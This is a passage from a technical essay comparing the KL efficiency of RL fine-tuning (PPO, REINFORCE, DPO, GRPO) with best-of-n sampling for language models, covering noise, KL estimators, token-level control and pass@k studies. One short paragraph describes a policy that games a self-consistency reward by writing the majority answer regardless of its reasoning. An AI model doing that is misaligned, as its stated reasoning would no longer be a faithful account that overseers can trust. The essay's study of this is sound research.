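- Spherical interpolation keeps the merged change as long as the originals. It raised the reward above that of either run, with slightly more KL.

The random-walk picture predicts both results. A plain average leaves the shared movement unchanged and halves the noise KL. When the two changes are at right angles, spherical interpolation is the plain average multiplied by 1.41, which enlarges the shared movement by 41% and restores the noise to its original size. Reward therefore rises while KL rises only a little, so some of the KL in these runs must have been specific to each run. Merging more policies, up to five, gave still more reward at a given KL.

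Ramé and colleagues also moved the merged policy part of the way back towards the reference policy, keeping, for example, 30% of the change in the weights. This alone is little evidence about noise, because under a square-root law any policy that keeps 30% of its movement keeps about 30% of its reward gain and 9% of its KL. But they also found that training for longer and then moving further back gave more reward even at low KL. Steady drift can't explain that improvement, because it would grow and shrink in proportion to the useful movement. Noise can explain it, because training four times as long and keeping a quarter of the change gives the same reward with a quarter of the KL from noise. It's also possible that the longer runs found better ways to earn reward.

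One comparison from the same experiments fits the noise explanation less well. At low KL, REINFORCE with a weak penalty towards the fixed reference policy matched the reward of the version with a moving-average anchor. It fell behind only when its reward levelled off. If the moving-average anchor helped mainly by removing noise, its advantage should have been largest at low KL. Ramé and colleagues also attribute the benefit to the penalty loosening gradually as the anchor moves, which would help later in training.

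### Giving credit to the right tokens

Training is also noisy because the reward model gives each response a single score, which doesn't show how much each token contributed. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and each contributes an independent, equally variable amount to the reward. If every token gets credit for the whole score, the signal for any one token includes the random contributions of the other 99. Crediting each token with only its own contribution would cut the variance of the signal to a hundredth without changing its average direction.

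In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) approximated this with the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each token when calculating the score. They divided each response's score among its tokens in proportion to these weights, then trained with PPO as usual. This changed neither the total reward for each response nor the optimal policy.

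On film reviews written by GPT-2, the new method got more reward than ordinary PPO at almost every KL. It also reached ordinary PPO's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. Ordinary PPO's curve of reward against KL was hook-shaped because its KL rose too far and then fell as training converged, with no loss of reward.

This is one of the better tests, since Chan and colleagues kept PPO's settings the same and changed only how they divided the reward. In a separate dialogue experiment, the value function's error was also much smaller with the divided reward. They attribute this to less variable targets, and expect it to improve estimates of the policy gradient. But they also expect those estimates to be less biased, and more samples would not remove bias, so the KL advantage could come from either less noise or less bias.

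Dividing the score equally among all tokens didn't have the same benefit on film reviews. Its average reward during training was 6.60, compared with 7.21 for ordinary PPO and 8.32 for the attention-based version. Equal division did help with long reviews. When Chan and colleagues required longer text, ordinary PPO became unstable and some runs collapsed, while every method that rewarded individual tokens stayed stable. The researchers did not search extensively for settings that might have stabilized ordinary PPO.

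### Errors in the value function and rewards that barely differ

If the value function's estimate of the expected reward for a prompt is wrong by δ, every response to that prompt gets an advantage that is wrong by δ. On average this makes no difference, because a policy can't make all of its responses more likely at once. But in a finite batch it raises the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of about

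$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward within the prompt. An error of twice the standard deviation makes the variance five times as large.

The same formula shows that a reward model can waste KL by giving very similar scores to different responses. The exact gradient shrinks in proportion to σ, so plain policy gradients learn slowly from such a model, even if it ranks every response correctly. Slow learning doesn't necessarily require extra KL, since the sampling noise from differences in reward shrinks by the same factor. But errors in the value function don't necessarily shrink. With δ = 0.2, reducing σ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the variance factor from 2 to 17. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

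Wu and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, removes the value function. It draws two responses to each prompt and uses the difference between their rewards, so any amount added to both cancels. On question answering, it reached a higher proxy reward than PPO at a given KL, with both 1-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies. The noise explanation predicts this result, but P3O also differs from PPO in treating each response as one action and in how it clips updates.

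### How much do training methods differ?

Researchers have found mostly modest differences between training methods, and their rankings of the methods conflict. If noise or some other flaw of PPO caused most of the gap with best-of-n, we might expect some other method to need far less KL.

Wu and colleagues compared P3O with an online version of DPO, which uses a reward model to rank fresh responses from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, DPO's KL was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. DPO also needed more KL than PPO for a given reward, although it reached a higher maximum reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO moves towards its ideal policy without ensuring that each intermediate policy balances reward and KL well.

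The original, offline form of DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so it avoids the noise of sampling and scoring new responses during training. On film reviews, DPO has reached more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO was trained directly on the true reward, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's disadvantage there. But in the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, PPO got a higher average reward than DPO. Ramé and colleagues chose REINFORCE because it had given more reward at a given KL than either PPO or DPO in earlier comparisons.

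Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, found that PPO and their own algorithm, KLQ, reached nearly the same reward at a given KL, even though the two methods look quite different. KLQ learns how much reward to expect after each possible next token, and the policy follows from those estimates. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, with a range of KL penalties, and the result held on both tasks.

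This result is evidence against blaming PPO's clipping, which KLQ does not use. It is weaker evidence about noise, because the two algorithms probably had similar amounts of it. Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO, and both algorithms drew fresh responses and estimated values in a similar way. Noise was also visible in the results, where reward did not rise smoothly with KL from one penalty setting to the next. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the differences between the two curves to chance.

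Some apparent improvements come from measuring KL differently. He and colleagues report that DAR, their method with two KL penalties, achieved more reward at a given KL than other online methods on three datasets. For DAR, however, they measured a weighted combination of the divergence from the reference policy and the divergence from the current policy. The divergence from the current policy is usually much smaller, so DAR's KL would look lower even if its policies were no closer to the reference policy.

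No training method in these comparisons reduces KL by anywhere near the factor of twenty in the WebGPT estimate. Every method has some noise, so the comparisons don't firmly limit how much of the KL comes from noise. But if noise were the main cause, a method with much less noise than PPO should have had a much lower KL.

### Batch size and gold reward

The most direct test would vary only the batch size and compare KL at equal reward. As the batch grows, the KL should fall towards a floor, and the KL that remains doesn't come from noise. None of these experiments ran this test. Ramé and colleagues and Sessa and colleagues both kept the batch size at 128.

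Only the film-review comparison of offline DPO with PPO plotted a separate gold reward against KL. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward, and one version of PPO optimized a reward model learned from preference pairs. DPO had more gold reward at every KL, but it differs from PPO in much more than noise, so this doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The other experiments plotted only the reward that the policies were optimizing. Ramé and colleagues explain that they optimized against the largest reward model available, so they had no larger one to use as the gold model. Noise should be no more likely to raise the proxy reward than the gold reward, so removing it should lower the KL needed for both. But Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved the proxy reward at a given KL without improving the gold reward, so a better proxy reward curve isn't enough to show that the gold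 reward also needs less KL.

Some outside judgements favour the less noisy methods. In the dialogue experiment by Chan and colleagues, an automatic judge preferred the policy trained with divided rewards to the one trained with ordinary PPO 69% of the time. GPT-4 preferred P3O to PPO 57% of the time. In comparisons with Mixtral, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, REINFORCE with an averaged anchor scored 0.07, while WARP, which added merging, scored 0.13 after its first round and 0.18 after its third. These results suggest the gains in proxy reward were at least partly real, but they compare finished policies rather than policies with equal KL.

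## Does it matter that training changes tokens while best-of-n selects whole responses?

It matters in practice but not in principle. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at its tokens, so the total is the same whether it is measured by token or by response. A policy that picks one token at a time can also match best-of-n's distribution of responses exactly. But a trained model has to get hundreds of next-token distributions right, and small errors in them add up, whereas the KL of best-of-n is at most log n, however long the response is.

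### The KL of a response is a sum over its tokens

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two policies is a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the *prefix*, meaning all the tokens before it. To get the KL, average both sides over responses from the trained policy. At each position, hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token first. This inner average is the KL between the two next-token distributions, so

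$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

When per-token KLs are added up to get the KL of a whole response, the prefixes must come from the trained policy, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out. Suppose the first token is A or B, each with a probability of 50% under the reference policy, and training raises A to 90%. The KL for the first token is 0.37 nats. If the later tokens have a total KL of 0.2 nats after A and 1 nat after B, the KL for the whole response is 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.65 nats. Using prefixes from the reference policy would give 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.97 nats, which is not the KL between the two policies in either direction.

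The same rule applies to best-of-n. Best-of-60,000 has a KL of 10 nats, or an average of 0.02 nats per token for 500-token responses.

### Reporting the mean instead of the sum

Some papers report the average KL per token. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, calculates it separately for factually supported and unsupported parts of a response. This average helps show where a model has changed, but it can't be compared directly with the KL of best-of-n, which is measured over whole responses. Chen and colleagues' stronger teacher had a KL of 0.041 nats per token, which adds up to 41 nats over a 1,000-token solution.

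The average KL per token can fall while the KL of the whole response rises. A policy that writes 300 tokens at 0.03 nats each has a KL of 9 nats. If further training makes it write 600 tokens at 0.02 nats each, the KL rises to 12 nats.

This mistake can't have created the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, because it makes the trained policy's KL look smaller.

### Estimating KL from samples

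With r again standing for the reference probability divided by the trained one, Schulman's three estimators have these biases on pairs of bell curves:

| Estimator | Formula | Bias at a KL of 0.005 | Bias at a KL of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | none | none |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.2% | 25% |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | none | none |

The estimator k2 works well when the policies are close, because its average then matches the KL to second order. For two bell curves of equal width, its average is KL + KL²/2. If the true KL is 10 nats, applying k2 to whole responses therefore gives an average of 60. Applying it to each of 500 tokens with a KL of 0.02 nats and adding the results gives 10.1. Coste and colleagues' high KL readings for PPO come from this estimator.

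k3 has no bias, but on whole responses it can still mislead. The ratio r averages 1, but a few rare responses with enormous ratios make up most of that average. In the bell-curve example with a KL of 10 nats, r has a standard deviation of about 22,000. A sample of a thousand responses will usually miss the enormous values, so the estimate comes out near 9 instead of 10.

Adding up k3 token by token avoids most of this, but not all. Suppose training has lowered a token's probability from 50% to 0.01%. The trained policy picks that token about once in 10,000 tries, and when it does, k3 is about 4,990. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) found that the variance of k3 can be unbounded. It recommends sampling responses from the trained policy, calculating the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at every position, and adding up the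 results. This estimate is unbiased and never has more variance than k1. It needs no extra passes through the models, which calculate all of these probabilities anyway.

k3 also loses its guarantee if the tokens come from another source, such as an older version of the policy. The result is still never negative, but according to the documentation page PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, it no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

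With enough samples from the right policy, k1, k3 and the exact token sums all agree, so the choice between them can't make PPO's KL look twenty times as high as best-of-n's.

### The same estimate can be a bad penalty

An estimator can give the right KL on average and still push the weights in the wrong direction when used as a KL penalty. Changing the weights affects the KL by changing both the log-ratio for each response and how often the policy produces that response. When the penalty is a term in the loss, the training code differentiates it directly, so its gradient accounts only for the change in the estimate itself, whereas subtracting the penalty from the reward accounts only for the change in how often responses occur.

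Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences in *A Comedy of Estimators* and tested them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, with penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | Place | Correct gradient on average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No, it averages zero | Unstable in some runs |
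| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable, but with lower scores |

Putting the k1 penalty in the loss is the fault that Tang and Munos found in open-source code. k3 in the loss is the usual choice in GRPO. At a coefficient of 0.05, the Qwen model solved 64% of test problems with k1 in the reward and 61% with k3 in the loss. The difference was larger on college physics questions, which were not part of the training, at 51% against 43%. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient.

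The penalty can also be applied to each token separately. In the correct gradient for a whole response, the penalty on each token includes its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a token-level penalty includes only the token's own log-ratio. In the example with A and B, the correct penalty favours A partly because later tokens diverge less after it, an effect the token-level penalty leaves out.

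Shah and colleagues did not plot reward against the KL that Gao and colleagues measured, so their results don't show which penalty is most KL-efficient. Faulty penalties can't explain the gap Gao and colleagues found in 2022, because their main comparison used no penalty.

### Small changes at every token

Best-of-n can return a response only if that response is among the n draws. The chance of this is at most n times the response's probability under the reference policy. So no response becomes more than n times as likely, and the KL can't exceed log n, however long the responses are.

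Training has no such limit. Suppose that wherever two tokens were equally likely before training, the model now picks one of them 60% of the time. Each such choice adds 0.02 nats of KL, so 500 of them add 10 nats, as much as best-of-60,000.

Changing individual tokens doesn't necessarily use more KL than needed. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that if the reward is a sum of independent contributions from the tokens, tilting each token separately gives the same reward and KL as tilting the whole response. Ten nats spread evenly over 500 equally important tokens would raise the reward by 4.5 standard deviations, which is the most any policy can gain for 10 nats if rewards are normally distributed. Best-of-60,000 also uses about 10 nats and gains about 4.3 standard deviations.

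But if only 50 of those tokens affect the reward, and training shifts all 500 by the same amount, then 9 of the 10 nats come from changes that don't affect the reward. Best-of-n avoids this because it selects only by score.

Such errors add excess KL exactly equal to the model's KL divergence from the exponential tilt with the same expected reward, so the chain rule applies to it too. If the model's next-token distributions are on average 0.02 nats away from those of the tilt, a 500-token response has 10 nats of excess KL, while a 50-token response has only 1. Errors too small to notice at any single token could therefore add up to a gap as large as the one in WebGPT.

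If this is a major cause, the gap should widen as responses get longer. One could test this by training on the same prompts with several length limits and comparing the KL of PPO and best-of-n at equal gold reward. None of the experiments comparing the two methods has done this.

### How a model could copy best-of-n one token at a time

Let u(y) again be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. Best-of-n returns y with a probability of about n π_ref(y) u(y)ⁿ⁻¹ when single responses are rare. (Beirami and colleagues give the exact version.) Now take a prefix and add up this probability over every response that begins with it. The total is n times the prefix's probability under the reference policy, times

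$$G(\text{prefix}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{completions from } \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(y)^{n-1}\big]$$

Dividing the total for the prefix with one more token by the total for the prefix alone gives the next-token probability:

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{G(y_{\le t})}{G(y_{<t})}$$

A model that used these probabilities would produce each response as often as best-of-n does, but from a single draw. Its KL and gold reward would also be the same as best-of-n's, so generating text token by token doesn't prevent a model from being as KL-efficient.

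The difficulty is learning G, which depends on how a response will score before most of it has been written. The average outcome isn't enough to determine G. Suppose the reference policy starts with token A 10% of the time, and A always leads to responses between the 45th and 55th percentiles, while token B leads to all the others. The average response is at the 50th percentile after either token, but best-of-10 lowers the probability of A from 10% to 0.2%, because a response near the middle almost never beats nine others.

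Larger values of n make G harder to learn. With n = 1,000, the top 0.1% of completions contribute almost two thirds of G at the start of a response. A network would need to be trained on many completions of similar prefixes to predict which prefixes lead to those top completions. Best-of-n doesn't need this prediction because it finishes all n responses before choosing one.

### Selecting tokens, blocks and whole responses

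Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, tested how much this prediction matters. They left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a second network, the *prefix scorer*, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. They then used its predictions V in two ways:

- Token by token, they multiplied each next-token probability by e^(λV), where λ sets the strength.
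- Block by block, they drew several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, kept the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeated this until the response ended.

They compared both with best-of-n on whole responses, PPO, and online versions of DPO and IPO. IPO is related to DPO and also learns from pairs of responses. Every method started from a small PaLM 2 model.

When the reward was the length of the response, choosing block by block matched best-of-n's reward at the same KL with far fewer samples. Six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL as best-of-50. This fits the usual formula if a response has about three blocks, since three rounds of best-of-6 and one round of best-of-50 both come to 2.9 nats. Both methods did better than PPO, and token-by-token control also did better than the trained policies.

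In helpful and harmless conversation, by contrast, token-by-token control improved little on the trained policies, and selecting blocks did much better but still didn't match best-of-n on whole responses. A much larger PaLM 2 model judged these answers, so best-of-n's advantage wasn't confined to the reward the methods optimized. On summaries of Reddit posts, selecting blocks beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-n.

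Prediction errors probably explain much of this pattern. Even with complete replies, the scorer picked the preferred one in only 63% of conversation test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. Smaller blocks, which require more frequent scoring based on less text, generally gave a lower win rate at a given KL in the conversation task.

Two features of the experiment make the disadvantage of small units look larger than it may be. Mudgal and colleagues used an upper bound on the KL of block selection, which adds log n − (n − 1)/n for every block, instead of measuring the KL itself. Short continuations are often identical, so there is less to choose between and the true KL is lower than the bound. Token-by-token control also uses the average predicted reward, which is a slightly wrong target. If the reward were the rank, token-by-token control would leave the odds of A and B unchanged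 in the earlier example, whereas best-of-10 almost eliminates A.

The experiment still shows that token-level control can have poor KL efficiency even when the language model's weights stay fixed. PPO has a similar prediction problem because its value function must also estimate the final reward from a prefix.

### Where training changes long responses

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, looked for the tokens that reinforcement learning changes in long mathematical solutions. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained on right-or-wrong rewards. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clip and no KL penalty. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter restrictions. At each position in the trained models' solutions, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models' next-token distributions.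 This divergence is a symmetric variant of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a solution, lower in the middle, and slightly higher again at the end. At most of the unchanged positions, the original model was already fairly sure of the next token. So training seems to have shifted some tokens more than others in these models, and the number of positions where the original model was unsure probably matters more than the total number of tokens.

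A few changes can still have a large KL. Raising a token's probability from 50% to 90% gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.10 but a KL of 0.37 nats, so 38 such changes would total 14 nats. Very small changes can also add up. A KL of 0.001 nats at each of 3,000 tokens would total 3 nats, about the same as best-of-50. The team also left out improbable tokens when calculating most of its divergences, which hides some small changes.

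The team then swapped tokens between the models to find out which changes mattered. It let the original model write each solution, but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed strongly. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, replacing about 38 tokens per solution raised accuracy from 8% to SimpleRL's level of 25%. Matching DAPO's 44% took about 280 replacements per solution, or 8% of the tokens. Conversely, putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into each SimpleRL solution lowered accuracy back to 8%.

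If a few strong changes are enough to recover all of the accuracy, then the weaker changes at the other positions added nothing measurable to it, and their KL was reward-irrelevant. The experiment doesn't show how large that KL was, because the team reported neither the KL of whole solutions nor the KL of the mixed policy. Measuring both would directly show how much of a trained policy's KL comes from small changes spread over many tokens.

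A KL penalty can affect which tokens training changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training that rewards a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own samples. Changing the reasoning adds to the penalty at many tokens, while changing only the final answer adds to it at a few, so the model incurs the smallest penalty for the reward by writing the most common answer regardless of its reasoning. That policy would have a low KL and a high reward, but its answers would no longer follow from its reasoning.

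## Can training reach responses that best-of-n cannot?

Training can make a response common even if the reference policy almost never produces it, whereas best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. In practice, this limits best-of-n to a KL of about 10 nats. This difference may help reinforcement learning reach higher gold rewards at high KL, but it probably doesn't explain why reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward.

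### How far n samples can go

Let F(y) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie, best-of-n returns y with a probability that Beirami and colleagues give exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The highest-scoring response, for which F(y) is 1, comes closest to the factor-of-n limit. If its probability is one in a million, best-of-1,000 returns it about 0.1% of the time. Best-of-n needs about 693,000 draws to return it half the time.

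For large n, the KL of best-of-n is almost exactly log n − 1, so reaching a KL of K nats takes about e^(K+1) samples. The last column below assumes Coste and colleagues' speed of about 700 GPU-hours for 12.5 million answers.

| KL in nats | Samples needed | GPU time for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,000 | 3 hours |
| 12 | 440,000 | 1 day |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 8 years |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10²² | 90 trillion years |

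WebGPT's PPO policy had a KL divergence of 12 nats, already near the practical limit for best-of-n. The policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained in 2026 ended at 112 nats or more, and best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁹ samples to reach even 112.

A high KL doesn't necessarily mean better responses, though. In a policy with a KL of 20 nats, responses are typically about 500 million times as likely as they were before training, and best-of-n needs at least 500 million samples to match that increase. But if most of that KL comes from changes that don't affect reward, best-of-n can match the policy's average score with far fewer samples. When rewards follow a bell curve, best-of-60,000 reaches an average score about 4.3 standard deviations above the reference policy's, and a trained policy is out of best-of-n's practical reach only if its average score is higher than that.

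### How training gets past the limit

Best-of-n always samples from the reference policy, while training stores each improvement in the weights, so the next round samples from a better policy. For example, thirty rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-2³⁰, which has a KL of 19.8 nats. Sampling alone takes over a billion draws to get one such answer. If a model could learn the result of each round exactly, training would need two draws per training example in each round, and the final model would produce such an answer in a single draw.

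This works when responses can improve a little at a time. Suppose the best responses have six independent features, each of which appears in 1% of the reference policy's responses and adds to the reward. Only one response in a trillion has all six. But for each feature, a batch of 128 contains about one response that has it, so training can reinforce the features separately. If every round doubles the odds of each feature, 57% of responses have all six after ten rounds. The KL is then about 23 nats, and training has used only 1,280 responses.

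If the reward requires all six features at once, training can't reinforce responses that have only some of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for GRPO. If every response in a group sampled for the same prompt fails, every advantage is zero, and the reward doesn't change the weights. With a success rate of one in a thousand, all eight responses in a group fail 99.2% of the time.

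Training on easier problems can sometimes teach a model the steps it needs for harder ones, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. In their five-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises success on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%.

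Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability, because a model with the lower rate would usually fail 128 times in a row. But best-of-n could reach the same 17% success rate with 76 samples and a perfect checker, and the training could need as little as 1.7 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n can need far more samples to match training on longer chains. With 20 steps, raising each step's success rate from 30% to 90% raises overall success from about 3 in 100 billion to 12%, and best-of-n would need 3.7 billion samples to match that.

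### Does the extra reach explain the gap in KL?

Beyond about 10 nats of KL divergence, training can keep finding higher-scoring responses when best-of-n can't, so some of its KL may come from producing responses that best-of-n would never return. This could help explain why Gao and colleagues found a higher peak in gold reward for PPO than for best-of-n.

But the limit on samples can't fully explain that peak, because once best-of-n's gold reward has started to fall, more samples would lower it further. To do better there, training has to find responses with higher gold reward than the reference policy's responses with similar proxy scores. Training's wider range of responses makes this possible, but the proxy doesn't score those responses any higher.

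At gold rewards that both methods reach, best-of-n finds good enough responses within a few nats of KL from the reference policy. Training therefore doesn't need more distant responses to do equally well, so its ability to reach them can't explain the extra KL unless it moves towards them early. For example, it might adopt a style of answer that the reference policy rarely used, at a high KL, and gain most of the benefit only later. Ordinary gradient steps make this less likely because they favour responses that are already common, but it could still happen if a change that helps on some prompts also produces unusual responses on others.

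We could test this by splitting the KL in another way:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] - H(\pi)$$

The first term measures how unlikely the trained policy's responses are under the reference policy. The second, H(π), is the trained policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. For the reference policy, the two are equal. Suppose both start at 100 nats and training adds 12 nats of KL. If the first term rises to 112 while entropy stays at 100, the policy has moved to responses that the reference policy rarely wrote. If the first term stays at 100 and entropy falls to 88, the policy has narrowed to fewer responses, which are on average as likely under the reference policy as before.

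Researchers could measure both terms at early PPO checkpoints whose gold reward matches that of best-of-4 or best-of-10. A large rise in surprise at similar response lengths would suggest that training had already moved toward responses the initial model rarely produces. A fall in entropy would suggest that training had instead concentrated probability on fewer responses.

### Do trained models solve problems that the original model can't?

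Researchers also debate whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, which equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker. So if the original model solves a problem within 256 attempts, best-of-n can solve it with a KL of at most 4.5 nats.

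Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew, with a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

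Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, which the original model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 problems, the model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning.

They also measured how likely the trained model's solutions were under the original model, using 16 solutions to each of two competition problems. Per token, the solutions were about as likely as the ones the original model was most likely to write. This suggests that the KL came from narrowing rather than from moving to distant responses. But two problems are a small sample, and an average per token can hide important changes. Ten tokens that each have a probability of one in a thousand add 69 nats to a solution's negative log-probability, but only 0.07 nats per token if the solution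 has 1,000 tokens.

The usual KL barely rises when a policy loses rare solutions. If correct solutions make up 1% of the reference policy's responses and training nearly eliminates them, the KL rises by only about 0.01 nats. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends penalizing the KL in the opposite direction, with the reference policy first, because this penalizes a policy for dropping the reference policy's solutions. Cutting the probability of correct solutions from 1% to one in a million would add 0.08 nats in that direction. When Yue and colleagues added a weak KL penalty to GRPO, accuracy with one attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

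*ProRL* (2025), which introduced a method for much longer training, argued that reinforcement learning can add abilities where the original model is weak. The method periodically resets the reference policy in its KL penalty, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the model back to its starting point. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, including several of ProRL's developers, tested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models with up to 16,384 attempts per question.

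They found that the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

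Even the newly solved questions may not be far beyond best-of-n. Outside mathematics, Wu and colleagues mostly used 1,024 or 2,048 attempts per question. Failing 2,048 times is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.15%, and at that rate best-of-n would have an even chance of solving the question with about 500 samples. Like Yue and colleagues, they also excluded the least likely tokens at each step. This made some responses impossible for the original model to produce, however many samples they drew, and some of those responses may have been correct.

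Whether a model loses rare solutions depends partly on what training rewards. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems from CodeContests. After GRPO, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They then trained the model to maximize *max@k*, the highest reward among k attempts, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes.

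Their method credits a response with the average best reward in the groups of k that include it. Suppose three programs pass none, half and all of the tests, and k = 2. The first two get equal credit, because the best reward is 0.5 when they are paired with each other and 1 when either is paired with the third. This weakens the incentive to produce safe, mediocre programs. On CodeContests, max@128 was 0.710 for the original model, 0.688 after one pass of GRPO and 0.718 with this method, so the method avoided GRPO's loss but gained little over the original. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, max@128 rose from 0.619 to 0.710.

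Training on a teacher's solutions can extend a model's reach further. Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In each of three further rounds, they found the problems at the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with GRPO. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the original models. Copying a teacher's solution can raise the probability of a response that the model would never have sampled, so neither the factor-of-n limit nor the lack of successful attempts applies. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone expands a model's reach.

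### A large KL for a modest gain

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid called RL-replace, which uses the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ and samples from the original model everywhere else. The table shows pass@k in percent and the KL divergence of best-of-k from the original model.

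| k | KL of best-of-k, at most | Original model | Trained model | RL-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model's advantage disappeared by 256 attempts, as in the earlier studies. But RL-replace solved more problems than the trained model at that point, so the token choices that improve accuracy don't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve. RL-replace also solved more problems than the original model, but that difference could be due to chance.

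Making likely responses even more likely didn't reproduce the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the original model with each response's probability raised to the fourth power, then rescaled. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, this did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. The exponential tilt would work differently because it favours correct responses rather than likely ones.

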